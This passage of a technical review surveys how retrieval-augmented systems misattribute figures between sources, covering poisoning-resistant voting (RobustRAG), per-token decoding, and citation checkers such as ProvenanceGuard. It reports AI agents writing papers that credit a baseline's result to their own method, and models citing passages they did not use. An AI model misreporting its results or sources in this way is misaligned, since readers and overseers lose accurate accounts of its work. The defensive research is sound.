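However, the passages were formulaic. Many contained phrases such as "the answer is", and a pattern-matching program with no language model scored 100%. After Kang and colleagues removed these phrases, their method got only 30% right on a sample of 100 questions, while the single prompts got 65% and 68%. The grouping rules still scored 100% when the researchers supplied the correct candidate for each document, so the errors came from the model's failure to extract the answer from a single short passage, which no combining rule can make up for.

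The rules also compare only the answers, not what each answer is about. They would report 1963 and 1956 as a conflict between sources, although each date is right for a different Michael Jordan. The two tavoridine results would also look like a conflict unless each run reported the dose with its answer.

### Voting, with a guarantee

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present RobustRAG, a system designed to resist planted passages. It combines separate answers in a way that limits how much any one passage can affect the final answer. They call this principle isolate-then-aggregate.

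The simplest version is for multiple-choice questions, where each passage produces one vote. Suppose the search returns ten passages and an attacker controls one of them. If the nine genuine passages vote six to three for an option, the attacker can make it six to four but can't change the winner. In general, the result is safe if

n₁ − n₂ > k′

where n₁ and n₂ are the genuine votes for the leading option and the runner-up, and k′ is the number of bad passages. This holds whatever the bad passages contain, so the researchers can prove it for a given question without trying any attacks.

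With Mistral-7B, the system answered 81 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly when there was no attack. For 71 questions, it was guaranteed to answer correctly even if one of the ten passages was bad. Free-form answers are harder to count because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest", look like different votes. The system therefore extracts keywords from each reply, keeps those that enough replies share, and has the model answer again using only those keywords. With this method, the guarantee covered 26% to 38% of questions, depending on the model and the question set.

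The guarantee covers only the answering step, not citations, and it assumes that the search returned no more than a fixed number of bad passages. The proof doesn't depend on what a bad passage contains, so a genuine but misleading document counts as one. The guarantee would therefore also hold against a single look-alike.

But a majority vote needs several passages that support the right answer, and only one passage may support the answer to a question about a named paper. If a doctor asks about paper A and the search also returns three other trials of tavoridine at 40 mg, the run that reads paper A might output "4 mmHg" while the other three output "11 mmHg". The doctor would then get the wrong figure by majority vote.

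### Choosing a document for every token

Xiang and colleagues also have a version for longer answers, which adds up the next-token probabilities from all the runs at every step. *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Corallo and Papotti, January 2026) instead takes each token from the run on a single document. The method stores a separate key-value cache for every document in advance. When a question comes in, the model runs on each retrieved document in parallel, and once more with no document to show what it would write from memory.

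Each run gives every possible next token a raw score. The software adjusts the scores for document k as follows:

ŝₖ = (1 + β)sₖ − βs₀ + γ log rₖ

Here sₖ is the raw score from the run with document k, and s₀ is the score from the run without documents. Subtracting s₀ favours tokens that the document makes more likely than the model's memory alone would. The document's relevance, rₖ, lies between 0 and 1 and combines the search and reranker scores. The software sets β at the first token and then keeps it fixed, while γ is 2.5 throughout. At each step, the software picks the token with the highest adjusted score in any document's run and adds it to the answer in all the runs.

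Suppose the answer so far is "In paper A, systolic pressure fell by", and the candidates for the next token are "4" and "11". The run with paper A gives them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.02, the run with paper B gives 0.02 and 0.60, and the run without documents gives 0.10 to each. Let β be 1, and let the relevance be 0.9 for paper A and 0.8 for paper B. Natural logarithms of the probabilities can stand in for the raw scores, since within a run the two differ only by a constant. For "4" in the run with paper A, the adjusted score is

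2 ln 0.80 − ln 0.10 + 2.5 ln 0.9 = −0.45 + 2.30 − 0.26 = 1.59

The same calculation gives the other three scores.

| Run | "4" | "11" |
|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 1.59 | −5.78 |
| Paper B | −6.08 | 0.72 |

The highest score is 1.59, so the software outputs "4", which is correct. But if the search had rated paper A at 0.6 and paper B at 0.9, which could easily happen with two such similar abstracts, "4" from paper A would score 0.58 and "11" from paper B would score 1.02. The relevance scores would then cause the software to attribute paper B's 11 mmHg to paper A, even though each run produced the correct figure for its own paper.

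In the published tests, the method depended heavily on these scores. Removing the relevance term cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 85% to 52%, and removing the subtraction of s₀ cut it to 70%. The table gives results for another small model, Mistral-Nemo, with 90 retrieved documents per question. The middle column is for MapReduce, a rival method in which the model summarises each document separately and then answers from all the summaries.

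| Question set | All in one prompt | Summaries | One document per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76% | 62% | 81% |
| HotpotQA | 64% | 56% | 66% |
| MuSiQue | 28% | 26% | 34% |
| QAMPARI | 74% | 85% | 71% |
| QUEST | 19% | 42% | 54% |

The method did better than a single prompt on four of the five sets, though some of the differences were small. An answer counted as right if it contained the expected words, so the results don't show whether the model attributed the answer to the right document.

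In the most favourable case, having the caches ready cut the time to the first token from 25.5 seconds to 0.14. The speedup was smaller for a complete answer. With 65,000 tokens of documents and a 512-token answer, the method was about 1.7 times as fast as a single prompt. The caches are also large, taking up 11 gigabytes for 1,222 passages averaging 74 tokens. Developers also need the model's full scores for every token, which most commercial APIs don't provide.

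### Questions that need several documents

The main objection to reading documents separately is that some questions need facts from more than one document, like the earlier bridge question about when the singer of Radiohead was born. Even when every run finds something useful, the combined answer may read like a series of unrelated notes, a complaint the NASA scientists had about their system.

The summaries in the table did worse than a single prompt on HotpotQA, which requires linking facts, and much better on QAMPARI and QUEST, which ask for lists of items scattered over many documents. A model that summarises one document at a time can collect list items without seeing the other documents, but it may leave out a detail that matters only when read with another document.

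Encoding the documents separately and then joining them in one prompt doesn't avoid the problem. In Corallo and Papotti's test, Yang, Chen and Chen's method of doing this scored 27% on HotpotQA, compared with 64% for an ordinary prompt.

Choosing a document for each token partly solves this problem. For the Radiohead question, the run with a passage about the band can supply the words "Thom Yorke". Those words enter the shared answer, and the run with the passage about the singer's birth can continue from them. Corallo and Papotti show the model switching between documents this way on a HotpotQA question. When they replaced the choice of a single document with a weighted average, accuracy with Llama fell from 64% to 56%, which suggests that the switching matters. Switching presumably works only when the model writes the linking fact before it needs it.

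They also report gains over a single prompt on LongBench's multi-document questions, including 62.6 against 56.3 on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B. This is weaker evidence because they treated each question's own material as one document and added two others at random, so the model didn't have to link facts between runs or tell similar documents apart.

Another option is to split the question, as Xiang and colleagues suggest. To learn how well paper A's recommended dose worked in paper B, someone could first find the dose in paper A and then look for that dose's results in paper B. *SupportChain* (2026) describes a system for small readers that works this way, inserting earlier answers into each new sub-question. One variant of its prompt also requires a passage number and an exact quotation for every candidate answer, which would leave a record of where each step came from. In any such chain, a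 mistake in the first step makes the next question wrong too.

Developers can also relax the isolation by putting several passages in each run, as RobustRAG allows. With groups of three, Mistral-7B regained the seven points it had lost on one question set by reading passages one at a time. The guarantee then covered fewer questions, because a bad passage could affect the other two in its group. To reduce misattribution, it would make more sense to group passages by document, so that each run contains all the retrieved passages from one document and no others.

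The amount of extra computation varies widely. With five documents and three rounds, MADAM-RAG can make 18 model calls, compared with one for an ordinary system. It used 72% of all the computing time in Korn's study, partly because the agents ran one after another. RobustRAG with ten passages took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as a single prompt, because each run processes a short text.

### How combining can mix the sources again

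MADAM-RAG's aggregator receives all the agents' replies in one prompt. If one reply is "4 mmHg" and another is "11 mmHg", the aggregator has to keep each figure with its paper, which is the same task the original reader failed. The task is easier for the aggregator because the replies are short and the irrelevant text is gone. But from the second round on, every agent also reads the aggregator's summary, so the agent for paper A may have the other paper's 11 mmHg in its prompt.

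RobustRAG's keywords could cause worse errors. Suppose the doctor asks what tavoridine does, and the two runs produce "10 mg lowered pressure by 4 mmHg" and "40 mg lowered pressure by 11 mmHg". With so few replies, all the keywords pass the threshold. The software sorts them alphabetically before the model writes the final answer, so the model would get the figures in the order "10 mg, 11 mmHg, 4 mmHg, 40 mg". The list doesn't show which result belongs to which dose, and its order suggests the wrong pairs, such as 10 mg with 11 mmHg.

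When each token can come from a run with a different document, one sentence can combine two sources. The run with paper A might supply "patients took 10 mg and their pressure fell by", and then the run with paper B might score highest and add "11". The software can record which run supplied each token, so a developer could flag any sentence that takes its dose from one paper and its result from another. Corallo and Papotti use such a record to illustrate how the model switches documents, but they don't test it as a way to catch misattribution.

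The studies score the final answer and not its attribution, so it is unknown how often a combining step makes these mistakes. The nearest figure comes from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), in which a small Llama model merged separate claims about a person into a biography. The researchers examined 20 outputs with errors and traced five to the merging. They considered such errors rare overall, but each biography concerned only one person, so the model had no facts about a second person to mix in.

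The safest way to combine the answers is to have software print each one under its document's name, with no model rewriting them. The doctor would then read "Paper A: 4 mmHg. Paper B: 11 mmHg." This is clear enough with two papers, but with 20 it would be tedious, and the doctor would have to do all the comparing. If a model turns the list into prose, the software can keep the list and check each sentence against it.

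## Checking each claim against the source it names

An answer can credit a finding to the wrong paper no matter how the system searched and read its sources, so some developers also check the finished text. Most automatic checks pool the evidence, so they would pass the claim that paper A found a fall of 11 mmHg even if that figure came from another paper. Alvarez and colleagues at the Spanish company Multiverse Computing built ProvenanceGuard, a checker that keeps the sources separate. It checks answers from agents that gather evidence with several tools, such as a patient-record system and a search engine for medical papers.

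A citation check can test whether the cited document supports the claim, whether the citations cover everything the claim depends on, or whether the document influenced the answer. ProvenanceGuard tests for support, which matters most to a reader like the doctor.

### From an answer to a verdict

ProvenanceGuard first splits an answer into claims that each state one fact. It tries to keep every number, unit and date unchanged, along with any words that name a source. In the answer that credits a patient's chart with a clinical trial's finding that empagliflozin reduced deaths, the stated source is the chart.

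Next, a router looks for the source most likely to have supplied the claim. An embedding model turns the claim into a vector q and each chunk of a source s into a vector e. The average of the source's n chunk vectors represents the whole source:

r(s) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

The router picks the source whose average points in the direction closest to the claim's:

ŝ = argmaxₛ cos(q, r(s))

The chart lists one person's diagnoses and medicines, while the abstract is about what empagliflozin does, so the router should pick the abstract.

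ProvenanceGuard then tests whether the chosen source supports the claim. A natural-language-inference model compares the claim with the most relevant passage in the source and judges whether that passage implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A separate rule rejects a claim containing a number that the passage lacks. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, uses these and other signals to estimate the probability that the source supports the claim. The claim passes if the probability is at least 0.65.

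Finally, the software compares the source it found with the source named in the answer. The abstract supports the claim about empagliflozin, but the answer attributes it to the chart, so ProvenanceGuard labels the claim a cross-source conflation and blocks the answer. If an answer names no source, the default expected source is the patient's records for facts about a patient and the literature for general medical findings.

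This last comparison is between kinds of source, not individual documents. Both tavoridine abstracts count as literature, so an answer that credits paper B's result to paper A would pass. In Alvarez and colleagues' example trace, everything returned by one literature search counts as a single source. The support test might still catch the error, but only if the claim keeps the words "paper A" and the passage keeps its title.

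### How well it worked

The main test used 361 claims from 40 answers. A small language model proposed the reference verdicts, and human experts reviewed them. ProvenanceGuard blocked 205 claims, including 138 of the 139 it should have blocked (the 138 is calculated from the published rates).

Precision, P, is the share of blocked claims that deserved it, 138/205 or 0.673. Recall, R, is the share of bad claims that the software blocked, 138/139 or 0.993. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

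F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.673 × 0.993) / (0.673 + 0.993) = 0.802

Blocking all 361 claims would have scored 0.556. The other systems in the table are existing checks that pool the evidence.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProvenanceGuard | 0.673 | 0.993 | 0.802 |
| MiniCheck | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.783 |
| Ragas faithfulness | 0.660 | 0.892 | 0.758 |
| AlignScore | 0.510 | 0.942 | 0.662 |
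| SummaC-ZS | 0.433 | 0.439 | 0.436 |

ProvenanceGuard's lead over MiniCheck could easily be due to chance. A large lead was never likely, because none of the 361 claims was labelled as a conflation. The scores therefore measure how well each system spots unsupported claims, which doesn't require keeping sources apart.

For the same reason, the test can't show how often agents mix up their sources. The 40 answers come from a collection of 281 in which the agent usually drew on a single kind of source, so it had little chance to mix them up.

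Unlike the pooled checks, ProvenanceGuard also identifies a source for each claim. It picked the right source for 85.8% of the 260 claims that had one, but no claim had more than two candidates, so a random guess would be right at least half the time.

To test conflation directly, Alvarez and colleagues made 50 answers that each contained one deliberate swap, crediting either information from a patient's chart to the literature or a published finding to the chart. ProvenanceGuard caught all 50. This is good evidence that the final comparison works when an answer names the wrong kind of source outright, though a chart and a journal abstract are about as easy to tell apart as two sources can be.

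### When the sources are nearly identical

Alvarez and colleagues also built a harder test from 59 questions, with about ten candidate sources per claim. Many candidates were on the right topic but belonged to the wrong patient. In the table, "relation" means whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it.

| Type of claim | Claims | Right source | Right source and relation |
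|---|---|---|---|
| All | 263 | 50.3% | 22.9% |
| Literature summary or exact citation | 15 | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| Chart and literature together | 67 | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Same topic, wrong chart or patient | 122 | 39.2% | 12.7% |
| Counts and summaries of records | 59 | 69.2% | 17.9% |

ProvenanceGuard was still good at deciding which claims to block (F1 score of 0.846), even though it often failed to identify their sources. Training seems to help a lot, but models trained on questions of this kind still got both the source and relation right only 47.8% of the time, measured on a slightly different set of claims.

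The router averages each document's chunks, which probably explains part of the difficulty. The average reflects the document's general subject and loses most of what any one sentence contributes. It can separate a chart from a trial, but not two asthma patients' charts or the two tavoridine abstracts. So when two documents are similar enough that a reader model takes a figure from the wrong one, the checker may confuse them too.

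When an answer names its source, a simpler check could skip the router and test the claim against that document alone. Paper A doesn't contain the figure 11 mmHg, so the rule about missing numbers would reject the claim, however similar paper B is. ResearchQA, the benchmark of questions about single papers, checks quotations in a similar way. The router is still useful when the answer names no source, or when someone wants to know which document a rejected claim belongs to.

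Even this simpler check depends on splitting the answer into claims well. ProvenanceGuard's rule-based splitter made 382 claims from text that a reference method had divided into 263. When a matched claim contained a number or other exact value, the splitter preserved that value only 56% of the time. The check also fails if the wrong figure appears in the named document in another role, as when a Treasury statement prints last year's total beside this year's.

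### Misattributed numbers that nobody planted

Naturally occurring examples come from a related setting outside RAG, in which AI agents run experiments and write papers about them. An agent's files can hold thousands of similar results, and the agent has to credit each figure in its paper to the right one. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers in 18 such papers against the agents' files. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

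Of the 256 numbers, 53 lacked proper support. Six of those were missing from the files, and the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, model or statistic. For example, one paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but the figure came from the baseline that the method was meant to beat. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way.

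A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same instructions as the human annotators and the three entries that best matched each claim, did better but still accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. Two people who independently labelled 48 of the claims agreed on 94% of them, so the task is fairly clear to a careful person, though difficult for a current model.

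Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that uses no language model. It finds every result with the right value and scores how many words its label shares with the text around the claim:

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

C is the set of words around the claim, and E is the set of words in the result's label and file name. The checker certifies a claim if its best score is at least 0.12 and is higher than the scores of ten slightly different numbers. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 passed because it matched a result labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38. Another figure, 0.1000, appeared 24 times in the files but failed because its best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11.

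Of the 85 claims that the checker certified, 78 were correct. It missed about half of the correct claims in the sample. When the team used embedding similarity instead of shared words, the checker confirmed 20 of 94 correct claims, down from 51. Labels for a mean and a standard deviation may differ by a single short code, a difference that embedding similarity can easily fail to reflect.

This checker would probably miss the tavoridine error. It skips whole numbers, so suppose the falls were 4.2 and 11.3 mmHg. The claim's words are "paper", "A", "systolic" and "fall", and the only result with the value 11.3 is labelled "paper", "B", "systolic" and "fall". They share three words out of five, so the score is 3 / √(5 × 4), or 0.67. That is far above 0.12, so the checker would certify the claim. Requiring the identifying word itself to match would fix this, if the software can determine which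 word that is.

### Whether the citations are complete

A citation can be relevant but incomplete. Suppose someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004, and another states that Kinshasa is the capital. An answer that gives the date and cites only the first document is correct, but the citation doesn't show that Kinshasa is the capital.

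Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, call this a citation failure, as opposed to a response failure, in which the answer itself is wrong. They built the CITECONTROL benchmark to measure the two separately. Each question comes with about 20 documents, and the researchers know which ones are needed to answer it. The table gives the share of needed documents that a model cited, counting only questions it answered correctly.

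| Model | One document needed (RepliQA) | Two to four needed (MuSiQue) | Two needed (NeoQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |

When a question needed one document, nearly all the failures were cases where the models gave the right number of citations but chose the wrong document. GPT-5.2 never made this error. That result is encouraging but limited, because most of the other passages came from the same article rather than from different articles with competing answers.

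On MuSiQue, about 30% of GPT-5.2's correct answers lacked at least one needed citation (calculated from the published counts). Those answers had one citation too few on average, and 89% of the citations they included were right. The strong model's main problem here was omission, which a check of only the citations present would miss because each of them may be accurate. For the doctor, an answer that 40 mg of tavoridine works better than 10 mg needs citations to both papers.

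Buchmann and Gurevych also tried to repair citations with a method called CITENTION. It chooses which documents to cite using a weighted sum of three measures for each document: the probability the model assigns to the document's label, the attention from the answer to the document, and the document's similarity to the question and answer. On MuSiQue, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 54.3% to 80.9% and Qwen3-32B's from 76.1% to 85.4%.

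Part of that gain may come from citing more documents. The models on their own tended to cite too few, while the method always cites one more than the question needs, and the score doesn't penalise the extra one. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance how many documents an answer needs. Obtaining the attention scores also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial systems.

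### Whether the document influenced the answer

Van Dort and Heuss call a citation faithful only if the model used the cited source. Testing for that requires changing the documents and seeing how the answer or its citations change.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence of the answer to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

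The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage does contain the claim's words, so a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it.

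On either reading, shared wording can affect which source the model cites. The tavoridine abstracts share most of their wording even before anyone alters them, so the model may cite either one regardless of where it found the number.

Removing a whole document is a more direct test of influence. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a system that removes each retrieved document in turn, has the model answer again, and scores the change:

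φ = 0.8 Δa + 0.2 Δc

Δa is the share of words that appear in only one of the two answers, out of all the distinct words in either, and Δc is the same measure for the cited documents. Suppose the system answers "11 mmHg" and cites paper A. Without paper B, it answers "4 mmHg" and still cites paper A. Two of the three distinct words appear in only one answer and the citation is unchanged, so φ = 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. Without paper A, it still answers "11 mmHg" but cites paper B, so φ = 0.2. Paper B had more influence than the cited paper A, as one would expect if the number came from paper B.

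Faizan and Alharthi ran their system on 7,405 HotpotQA questions using Qwen2.5-3B, an even smaller model. The system answered 53.5% correctly and scored 71.6% on citing the right titles. They turned off the removal step for this run because, with ten documents per question, it would have required eleven answers to each one. The run therefore did not measure how the documents influenced the answers.

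Faizan and Alharthi report the results of removing documents for one question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right articles. According to the scores, only one of those articles had much influence, while seven of the eight uncited documents did. They call this a citation-influence gap.

This example is weak evidence for such a gap. The average score over the ten documents was 0.97, and the maximum is 1, so even the lowest was at least 0.65. Removing almost any document changed nearly all the words, which could mean that the model just phrased its answer differently. The cut-off for "influential" is also normally the median score, so at least half of the documents will usually be above it.

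As with the Treasury statements, removing one document may have no effect if another repeats the figure. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports that repeated evidence distorts the results of both removal tests and citation scores that accept only one location as correct. Removing all the documents that repeat the figure together would at least show whether the figure mattered.

Measuring influence is mainly useful for diagnosis, because it can help a developer find out whether a neighbouring document caused an error. But a document can also influence an answer legitimately, for instance by giving the model something to compare. The doctor needs to know what paper A found, and a support check can establish this even if the model took the figure from memory.

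### Repairing an answer that fails

After ProvenanceGuard blocks an answer, it can correct the attribution, rewrite the claim from the evidence, or delete the claim, and then run the check again. In one example, an answer cited the medical literature as the source for the fact that a patient, Felipe Costa, had asthma. The repaired answer cited his patient history.

ProvenanceGuard blocked 173 of the 281 full answers. Every repaired version passed the second check, but in 144 of them the software had replaced content it couldn't verify with a cautious statement that made no factual claim. The other 29 passed without this fallback. Many of the blocked answers may have had little wrong with them, because a single rejected claim blocks the whole answer, and in the 361-claim test the software rejected 67 of 222 good claims. The same software checked the repairs, so their pass rate doesn't show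 that the new answers were accurate or useful.

The right repair for a misattribution depends on the question. If the doctor asked about tavoridine in general, the 11 mmHg figure only needs its citation changed to paper B. If the doctor asked about paper A, the system has to report that paper's figure of 4 mmHg instead. A repair tool therefore needs the original question as well as the rejected claim.

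Finding a new source for a claim carries risks. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a system in which a keyword search proposes another passage and a separate checker accepts or rejects it. The checker is essential because keyword search doesn't distinguish passages that support a claim from those that contradict it. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a tool for correcting page citations and warns that such a tool may attach an invented claim to a plausible page or delete a true statement.

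Deleting everything that fails a strict check could do more harm than good. In the final test of the checker for agents' papers, 19 of the 31 numbers that it didn't certify were correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend certifying what the strict checker can confirm, using a language model to sort the rest, and leaving the final decision on those to a person. Of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted, 51 were correct.
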